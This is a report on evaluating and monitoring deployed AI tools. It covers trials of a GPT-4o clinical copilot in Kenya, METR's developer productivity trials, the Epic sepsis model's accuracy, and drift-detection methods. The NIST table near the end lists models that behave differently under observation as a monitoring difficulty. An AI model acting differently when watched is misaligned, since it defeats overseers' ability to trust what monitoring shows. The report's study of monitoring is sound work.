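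One of the most thoroughly studied tools is AI Consult, which belongs to Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most of Penda's patients. Whenever an officer completes an important field of the medical record, AI Consult sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The officer then sees a green tick, a yellow bell that they can ignore, or a red pop-up that they have to acknowledge, but they still make every decision themselves.

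### Benchmark scores for the underlying models

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) cites benchmark results in support of the tool, AI Consult. Scores on HealthBench, OpenAI's own health benchmark, doubled between GPT-4o and the later model o3, and leading models often did better than experts at diagnostic reasoning and at summarising clinical notes. OpenAI concluded that "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor." AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, which had the lower of the two HealthBench scores.

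*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) reports a benchmark from a more similar setting, where language models also outscored clinicians, even when the models answered in Kinyarwanda. Each model response cost less than a five-hundredth as much as a clinician's. But none of these benchmark scores depends on whether a clinician reads the advice and acts on it.

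### The quality improvement study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Some of the researchers work for Penda and others for OpenAI, which paid for the study. The paper gives the total number of visits as 39,849, but its table adds up to 39,579. OpenAI's announcement gives 20,859 visits with the tool, while the table gives 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits.

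The error rates come from a much smaller sample. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results use only the visits from March onwards. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (95 percent interval 7 to 24) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18). They also made 32 percent fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10 percent fewer in ordering tests. Diagnostic errors occurred in about 29 percent of visits with the tool and about 35 percent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 percent with it and about 57 percent without.

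The doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement usually makes a difference between groups look smaller, so it is unlikely to have created this one. A more serious problem is that the doctors saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool typically wrote 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. A clinician who had always asked about allergies, but only now wrote down the answer, would seem to have become more thorough. This matters most for history-taking, which showed the largest improvement.

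Korom and colleagues also had two language models rate the notes. The models' ratings showed reductions in treatment errors of 19 and 22 percent, both larger than the doctors found. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the larger reductions could be an instance of Goodhart's law, since clinicians with the tool had already revised their notes to satisfy a language model's checks.

In the first month, clinicians often ignored the tool, and treatment errors were only 4 percent lower with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, and ran the tool silently for clinicians without access so that it could compare the two groups. The share began at 35 to 40 percent in both. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20 percent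 among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40 percent among the others. Penda had also fixed slow responses and rewritten the model's instructions, so the coaching may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a clinic that buys similar software and skips the coaching would probably get results closer to those of the first month.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of those seen by clinicians with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of those seen by clinicians without it (*p* = 0.23). Only about 39 percent of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' later choices were a poor guide to quality. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (8 percent versus 12 percent), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

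### Why the trial randomised clinicians

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool's effect on patient outcomes. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, 52 with the tool and 51 without it. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group they were in. The researchers counted treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two family doctors independently judged each reported event.

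Randomising patients would have been simpler, but each officer would then have had to switch between using the tool and working without it. An officer who gets an alert about a missing temperature reading will probably remember to take the next patient's temperature, whichever group that patient is in. Patients in the control group would then benefit from the tool, and the difference between the groups would shrink. Penda's earlier data suggest that this risk was real, because clinicians with the tool began avoiding mistakes before it pointed them out. Over the quality improvement study, the share of their visits in which the clinician's first entry triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent, while the share for clinicians without the tool stayed at 45 to 50 percent.

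Agweyu and colleagues therefore used cluster randomisation, in which researchers assign whole groups of people together. Here a cluster was all the patients of one officer. As with many conversations from one person, the price is a loss of information, because a careful officer's patients tend to do well together. With *m* patients per cluster and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, a trial needs more patients by a factor of

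1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

The researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.006 between patients of the same officer. On that assumption, 9,000 patients provide as much information as 6,000 independent ones.

Some contamination probably remained, which would make a real effect look smaller. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other, and a configuration error briefly gave some control officers access to the tool. The trial also began four days after Penda's earlier rollout ended, so unless the researchers kept the same groups, some control officers had already used the tool for weeks.

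### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). The odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were about 1.08 times as high with the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95 percent interval 0.55 to 1.08), which suggests lower odds of failure with the tool but is also compatible with no effect.

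The most likely reason for the reversal is that the groups had different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients with the tool but only 9 percent of those without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2 and 13 percent. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman than at Pipeline for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw comparison counts those failures against the tool. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

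| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 18 of 600 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic Y | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, yet the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients it is used for come from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Random assignment makes such imbalances unlikely in a trial with thousands of units, but this trial assigned only 103 officers.

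The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, although it deserves less confidence than a result visible in the raw counts, because its direction depends on a statistical model. Agweyu and colleagues also lost touch with 61 patients in the tool's group and 29 in the other. Those are small shares of the total, but with only about 100 failures per group, a few failures among the missing patients would shift the estimate. The model's estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent results, because a model of this kind pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

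### Better notes without better outcomes

A panel of doctors reviewed 2,000 records from the trial. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis, an appropriate treatment plan and a comprehensive note were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool. These are process measures, which describe how clinicians work rather than patient outcomes such as treatment failure.

Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions seen in primary care clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. Penda's figures are consistent with this. In the quality improvement study, doctors found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but in the trial, treatment failed for only about one patient in 50. If failures fell by the same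 13 percent as treatment errors had, the failure rate would go from 2.0 to about 1.7 percent. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2 to 1 percent, so the tool could do as much good as the earlier study suggested and still produce a result like the trial's.

Some benefits may also appear after the trial's 14-day follow-up, since better treatment of high blood pressure prevents strokes over years. But the researchers found no clear difference in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure or started treating it, in the correct use of antibiotics, or in referrals of malnourished children.

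Another explanation is that the notes improved more than the care. Officers could improve a written plan by copying in the tool's suggestions, yet give the patient the same treatment. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested for such a difference in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient, drafted a care plan, received a language model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the draft and the revised plan without being told which was which. The health workers' plans did not affect care, so the study could not measure health outcomes, but the doctors could check each plan against their own examination of the patient.

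The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients, and in 95 percent of encounters they said that the model had helped them provide better care. The doctors who had met the patients found some error in 64 percent of the first plans and in nearly as many of the revised ones, and the difference of 0.9 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The revised plans left out needed medicines slightly less often, by 2.5 points, but included more tests of no clinical use. Laboratory results showed that the model's comments led health workers to drop unnecessary malaria tests for about 4 percent of patients, but to add unnecessary tests for urinary infection (4 percent) and anaemia (5 percent). The health workers did not catch significantly more real cases of any of the three conditions.

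Academic doctors also rated the plans for 59 of the patients, using only the written records. They found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised versions. For the same patients, the doctors who had met them reported a drop of less than 4 points, which again could be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic doctors, who had more training, may have better understood the long-term value of treating high blood pressure, or that the treating doctors may have known which patients were unlikely to benefit from more aggressive treatment. The 59 cases were unusual because the researchers chose patients whose plans had extreme or sharply changed ratings.

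Raman and colleagues write that the health workers thought well of the revised notes, but that opinion came from the academic reviewers. This matters for Penda because both studies there measured the quality of care by having doctors read notes. Abaluck and colleagues' results suggest that this method can overstate an improvement. How much it overstated the improvement in Nairobi is unknown, because the tools and staff were different.

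### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases, mostly so in 424, neutral in 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 31, and plainly unsafe and inappropriate in 11. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232.

The panel considered only 284 of the officers' 1,000 decisions justified. Only 232 officers had ignored the advice, so at least 484 of the other 716 decisions came from officers who had followed at least some of it. Since most of the advice was good, the usual mistake was probably to follow only part of it. The review cannot show how often the tool stayed green when it should have raised an alarm, because the panel saw only red alerts.

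Officers also followed bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier version of the tool, which Penda used in 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8 percent), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Clinicians changed their notes after only 38 percent of all encounters, so they adopted harmful advice more readily than they responded to the tool overall. Sivanathan and colleagues report that the most common type of harmful recommendation was an unsuitable medicine, and that follow-up found no patient who had come to harm.

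Penda's own staff had audited 100 replies from the same tool in its first months and found none harmful. If the true rate was 7.8 percent, the chance of finding none would be below one in 1,000. The two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards or seen advice of different quality. A clinic that audits its own tool should have outsiders rate some of the same replies.

The health workers in Nigeria were no better at filtering the model's recommendations. They followed about a third of them, and chose the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Human review is often the main safeguard in such deployments, but it was a weak one in these clinics.

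Because officers often ignored the tool, the trial estimates the effect of offering it, which can be much smaller than the effect of using it. Lobentanzer (2026) describes the same problem in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, a review of field evidence. In a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, 238 physicians had access to one of two AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, or to neither. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by 9.5 percent. The other had no detectable effect, although its maker, Microsoft, had advertised savings of five minutes per consultation. A hospital deciding whether to buy a scribe needs to know the effect of offering it, since its own staff will probably ignore it at times too.

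### No useful effect, or one too small to detect

The Kenyan trial can be interpreted in two ways. The first is that the tool mainly improves paperwork and has no useful effect on patients. The main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance did not change significantly, the raw counts were slightly worse with the tool, and officers prescribed much as before.

On the second reading, the tool has a benefit that the trial was too small to detect. The best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. If the true odds ratio were 0.77, the width of the interval around it implies that a trial like this would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant effect. Such an effect would still be worth having, since the language model cost about 4 US cents per patient and preventing one failure among 200 patients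 would therefore cost 8 dollars in model fees. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient, although neither figure includes the cost of software, training and coaching.

The data do not show which reading is right. However, the interval excludes a halving of treatment failures, which the researchers had designed the trial to detect, as well as anything more than a small increase in failures. This is a reasonable case for a clinic to keep software it already has, but a weak case for an expensive rollout meant to improve patients' health.

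The evidence on rare harms is much weaker. Seventeen patients without the tool and 14 with it went to hospital or died, giving an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94. The tool could have nearly doubled the odds of these outcomes without the trial detecting it. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, but later explain that the trial was too small to establish this for rare events.

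### Developers who would not work without AI

A programmer can use an AI assistant for one task and switch it off for the next, so researchers can randomise tasks instead of people. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials this way (METR 2026). In the first, from early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. Lobentanzer reports that the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (interval 2 to 39 percent longer). In an earlier trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, developers who each had to build the same small web server finished 56 percent faster with it. That task resembled a benchmark question, with clear requirements and no old code to understand.

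The developers' mistake is another reason to be cautious about self-reports. One such report is a survey at Penda, in which all the clinicians with the tool who answered said it had improved the care they gave.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

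If developers hold back tasks that AI speeds up, the trial understates how much time AI saves. Suppose 100 tasks each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 250 of 1,000 hours, or 25 percent. If developers hold back 30 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes only 70 tasks, and AI saves 100 of 700 hours, or about 14 percent.

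Some developers were also less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the completed tasks make work without AI look faster than it was. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any single task had taken.

METR concludes that the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, because developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. This seems right, although such expectations were badly wrong in the first trial. The slowdown found in that trial is no longer a good guide to what AI does for programmers, since the tools it tested are almost two years old.

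One design METR is considering would assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, much as Agweyu and colleagues did with clinical officers. Developers could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Refusals could be a problem wherever people depend on a tool, so the best time to set up a control group is before most of the staff have used it.

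### Cost, delay and small groups

Agweyu and colleagues considered extending their trial to detect a change in hospital admissions and deaths, but decided against it. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference would require more than 100,000 patients, which would take nearly two and a half years at the original trial's pace of about 113 patients a day. Routine data would be cheaper, as Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, but its ordinary follow-up calls reached only 39 percent of patients. The trial's staff, who kept calling until they got an answer, lost contact with fewer than 1 percent.

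Publication takes time too. The last patients enrolled in July 2025, Nature Medicine received the paper in December, and it accepted the final version in June 2026. GPT-4o was by then an old model, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for its time rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do. A newer model might catch errors that GPT-4o missed. But the panel already rated 92 percent of the red alerts as at least mostly appropriate, so better advice in those alerts would not solve the larger problem, which is that officers followed only parts of it. When Abaluck and colleagues gave their model the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its comments improved, but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. The finding of little or no benefit may therefore hold for newer models, though only another trial could confirm that.

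A finished trial cannot show whether the tool later becomes less effective. If OpenAI changed the model or the officers stopped reading the alerts, Penda would need a new comparison. It could keep a small, randomly chosen group of officers without the tool and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other officers' patients every few months. Because treatment fails for only 2 percent of patients, even a large change would take a long time to detect, so Penda would also need faster signals, such as the rate of unresolved alerts.

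The trial also had far too few older patients to show whether the tool helps or harms them. Only 136 patients in the main analysis were over 55, and at the overall failure rate, about three of them across both groups would have had a treatment failure. The researchers also excluded patients who needed emergency care, those who could not give informed consent because of impaired mental capacity, and those they could not contact afterwards. The last exclusion is hard to avoid in a trial that depends on phone calls, but it leaves out patients without a reliable phone, who may also find it hardest to return to the clinic when a treatment fails.

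## Monitoring systems after release

After a trial ends, an operator can judge a system only from the data that ordinary work produces. These data accumulate for as long as people use the system, so they can reveal a decline that begins a year after the trial. But they lack a control group, and often nobody has checked whether the system was right.

### From operating data to an alarm

If the clinic wants to know whether its advice tool is getting worse, accuracy alone is a risky indicator. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models 200 radiology questions under several set-ups. When the models used a multi-step search of a radiology reference site instead of a single search, average accuracy rose from 76.0 to 78.1 percent. But the share of answers that could plausibly lead to harm or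 serious mismanagement also rose, from 9.6 to 10.3 percent, and the share that were both dangerous and stable when the researchers repeated the question rose from 5.7 to 8.0 percent. These are benchmark results, and the increase in the overall share of dangerous answers is small, but a clinic that made the same change and tracked only accuracy would have recorded an improvement.

The clinic decides to have a doctor check 100 replies a week, count the wrong ones, and count separately those that could have hurt someone. Over a few ordinary months the doctor finds about 10 errors a week, which becomes the baseline. The clinic should also decide in advance how large a change will lead to action, because a bad month is easy to explain away. *SMART*, a 2026 proposal for documenting clinical AI, includes a sample plan of this kind. Each quarter the hospital checks whether predicted risks match what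 happened and how well the model ranks patients in each subgroup. It revalidates the model if the condition's prevalence shifts by more than 10 percent or ranking performance falls below a set limit. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review, reports that Dolin and colleagues found a monitoring plan for only about 9 percent of the healthcare AI models that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved.

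The weekly count depends on the doctor's standards as well as on the tool. To separate the two, the clinic can mix a few undated replies from the baseline months into each batch. If the doctor marks more of those replies as wrong than before, the doctor's standards have changed and the tool may have stayed the same. The clinic also keeps a separate count for interpreted conversations.

It then needs a rule for telling a decline from a run of bad luck. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a simple one:

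*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of errors in week *t*, and *k* is an allowance set somewhat above the normal number. Weeks with more than *k* errors raise the sum and weeks with fewer lower it. It never drops below zero, so a long good spell cannot build up credit that would hide a later decline. The clinic investigates when the sum passes a threshold. If it wants to catch a rise from 10 errors to 15, it can set *k* halfway between them, at 12.5, and the threshold at 10:

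| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 replies (*x*) | 9 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Cumulative sum (*S*) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 12.5 |

The alarm comes in week 7. A rule that tested each week separately, with a threshold three standard deviations above normal (here, more than 19 errors), would never have raised one.

A lower threshold detects a rise in errors sooner but causes more false alarms. With a threshold of 10, a lasting rise to 15 errors takes about five weeks on average to trigger the alarm, and false alarms are roughly ten years apart. A threshold of 5 cuts the delay to about three weeks but produces a false alarm about once a year. If the doctor checks only ten interpreted conversations a week, a rule with equally rare false alarms needs more than two months to detect that errors have doubled from one to two.

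### Four causes of an apparent decline

An alarm shows that the count has changed but not why. The cause may be drift, which is a change over time in a system's inputs, the system itself, or the relation between inputs and correct answers. The count can also rise because different people have started using the tool.

| Cause | Example in the clinic | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | A flu wave brings more messages about fever, which the tool has never handled well | Compare recent messages with those from the baseline months |
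| Changed relation between inputs and correct answers | A new infection is spreading, so a cough that used to call for rest now calls for a test | Have doctors answer old messages again by today's guidance |
| Updated model | The supplier replaces the model behind the tool | Run a stored set of old messages again and compare the replies |
| Changed mix of users | More patients need an interpreter | Compare error rates within each group |

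The stored messages work as a small private benchmark that can reveal an update even when the supplier keeps the product's name, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. The clinic should run each message several times, because a language model can answer the same message differently on different days. A steady score on the stored set makes an update an unlikely cause, but it is weak evidence of how well the tool handles messages unlike the stored ones.

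The remedy also depends on the cause. If an update caused the change, the supplier can reverse it, which is not possible when the cause is a new infection. If only the mix of users has changed, as in the earlier example of the town, the clinic needs to improve service for the group in which the tool makes more errors.

Several of these causes affected hospitals at once in early 2020. Many hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients and cut the total number of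 patients by 35 percent, from 10,159 to 6,634. Even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have covered only 14 percent of the remaining patients. There were 1,363 alerts, so the loss of healthier patients cannot explain the whole rise.

Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so some or most of the extra alerts may have been correct. The University of Michigan paused the alerts anyway, after nurses said there were too many. Even correct alerts might have been of little use, because the hospitals had built their responses around bacterial sepsis and the new patients had a virus.

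### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found a much lower AUC than Epic had.

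| | Epic | University of Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 405,000 patient encounters | 38,455 hospitalisations, 2018–2019 |
| What counted as sepsis | Cases billed as sepsis | Cases that met clinical criteria |
| Timing | Sepsis began when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics | Scores from after a clinician had intervened did not count |
| AUC | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |

The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18 percent of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67 percent. Only 843 of the hospitalisations with an alert, or 12 percent, involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with the condition. In only 183 of these 843 cases had the patient not already received antibiotics in time.

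In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic's definition made the task easier. The model's first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors had already recognised the infection. In 2024 another Michigan team evaluated the model using only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, and it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

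Epic replied to the 2021 study that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it reduces false positives (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would partly address the complaint about too many alerts, but the model would then have missed more than the 67 percent of sepsis cases it missed in the study. The change would also leave the AUC the same, because the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

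Michigan's figure was not valid everywhere either, since the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside validations (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

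Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that used it. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The old version, running silently on the same patients, reached 0.65 to 0.84. The new version is clearly better, but at a threshold that catches 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flags have sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or get far too many alerts.

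These figures also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, since Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases. The study did not test whether the model saves lives.

The new version's measured performance still depends on how sepsis is defined. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it for almost six months at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network, without showing the scores to clinicians. On the same 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. A hospital that switched definitions between two reports could therefore record a lower AUC even if the model performed no worse. Dutta and colleagues calculated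 the AUC each week with the definitions fixed and detected no drift.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still had the first. The first version was already weak when Michigan tested it, so the problem was not gradual decline. An alarm that compares each month only with earlier months would never have gone off, so a hospital needs to test a model on its own patients before treating its current performance as a baseline.

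### Correct answers that arrive late or never

The rules above assume that someone knows which outputs were wrong. Suppose the clinic can check 70 percent of the tool's cases, because those patients came back or answered a call, and that 5 percent of the checked cases are wrong. These errors amount to 3.5 percent of all cases. The unchecked 30 percent could all be right or all be wrong, so the overall error rate lies anywhere between 3.5 and 33.5 percent. If the clinic can check a share *c* of cases and finds an error rate *e* among them, the overall rate *E* satisfies

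*c* × *e* ≤ *E* ≤ *c* × *e* + (1 − *c*)

The width of this range equals the share of cases that were not checked, so a clinic with ten times as many patients but the same unchecked share would have an equally wide range. If the error rate among checked cases doubled to 10 percent the next month, the new range would be 7 to 37 percent. That overlaps almost entirely with the old range, so the data alone could not prove that the overall error rate had risen.

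Most operators deal with this by assuming that the unchecked cases resemble the checked ones. This is often a poor assumption, because patients who do not answer the phone may be back at work or in hospital. A better method is to pick some of the unchecked cases at random and follow up each one until it is resolved. If the clinic does this for 100 cases and finds 12 errors, its estimate of the overall rate is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 12 = 7.1 percent, with a standard error of about 1 point. The range for the overall rate would narrow from 30 points to about 4.

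Delayed outcomes cause a different error. A patient who got bad advice may return within three days, while the clinic may count advice as right only after 30 days without a return. The clinic then knows mainly the failures among last week's cases, so the tool always seems to have just become worse. The clinic can avoid this by comparing cases of the same age, such as failures within seven days this month and in each earlier month.

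### When a warning prevents what it predicts

Suppose a model alerts nurses to 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help. The nurses respond and prevent 30 of the 40 from deteriorating, so the records show only 10 patients who deteriorated after an alert. The model was right about 40 patients, but its apparent precision is 10 percent, and that figure would fall further if the nurses prevented more cases.

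Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When the model's alerts increased the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the observed share of events that the model caught was about 40 percent below its true value, and the observed precision was about 65 percent below, although the model had not changed. A hospital that took these figures at face value might switch off a model whose alerts were leading to effective treatment.

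Withholding alerts for a random group of patients would give an honest comparison, but that becomes hard to defend once staff rely on the alerts. The hospital could track patients' outcomes instead, though they also change with the season and with other treatments. Ansari and colleagues propose adding the prevented events back in:

true precision = observed precision + (prevented events ÷ alerts)

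In the example, this is 0.10 + 30/100 = 0.40. The hospital can't observe the 30 directly, so it has to estimate it from how many more patients now get treatment and how well the treatment works. The estimate of how well the treatment works is biased if doctors treat sicker patients for reasons missing from the records. The method also allows only one prediction per patient, whereas the sepsis model updates its score every 15 minutes.

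If the model affects care only through its alerts, patients without an alert get the same care as before, so the share of them who deteriorate is a fair measure of what the model misses and needs no correction. This share does not capture a rise in false alarms, but it is easy to track and directly relevant to safety.

Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 validation, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompted both steps therefore helped make its own prediction count as correct. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived and that the old version had already been sending alerts. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores, which a hospital can do only before it puts a model into use.

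### Users' acceptance is not correctness

Many operators collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because they cost almost nothing to gather. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied these ratings for a language model that staff at an academic medical centre use to ask questions about patients' records. Between September 2025 and April 2026, staff had 74,729 interactions with the model and rated 1,196 of them, or 1.6 percent. In the last four and a half months, they rejected about 39 percent of the rated replies that the researchers analysed. If that share held throughout, the rejection rate over all interactions could be anywhere from 0.6 percent, if staff would have rejected none of the unrated replies, to 99 percent, if they would have rejected them all.

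The raters were not typical users. Resident physicians used the system often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated it more often than most. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 replies, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. One physician complained of false information, and another said a summary left out a pacemaker and the reason for admission. The nurse practitioners may have needed only an overview, or they may have missed similar faults. It is unclear which, because nobody checked the replies against the records.

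Unell and colleagues used the earlier ratings to predict, before the system replied, whether a user would reject the answer. Over the four and a half months, their predictor had an AUC of 0.72. It did only slightly worse without the text of the question, predicting from just the user's profession and department and which model would answer. A rating therefore depends a good deal on who gives it. If more cardiologists started to leave ratings, the rejection rate would rise even if the system had not changed. The rate could also fall while the system was getting worse, if the most critical users stopped using it.

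Ratings are still useful for finding cases to examine, and a doctor can verify the complaint about the pacemaker in minutes. Measuring an error rate requires a qualified person to check a random sample of replies against the record, including replies that users liked.

### What practitioners told NIST

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked people who do this work what stands in their way. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report known as NIST AI 800-4, describe three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first had 33 experts from federal agencies, the second 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the third 157 members of a NIST consortium. (The report also speaks of more than 250 participants, but these figures add up to 216.) The researchers sorted notes of what participants said, together with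 excerpts from 87 papers, into six categories of monitoring:

| Category | Question | Examples of reported difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable correct answers, no agreed baselines, drift that is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they want |
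| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Models that behave differently under observation |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Complex and changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No agreed measures of benefit |

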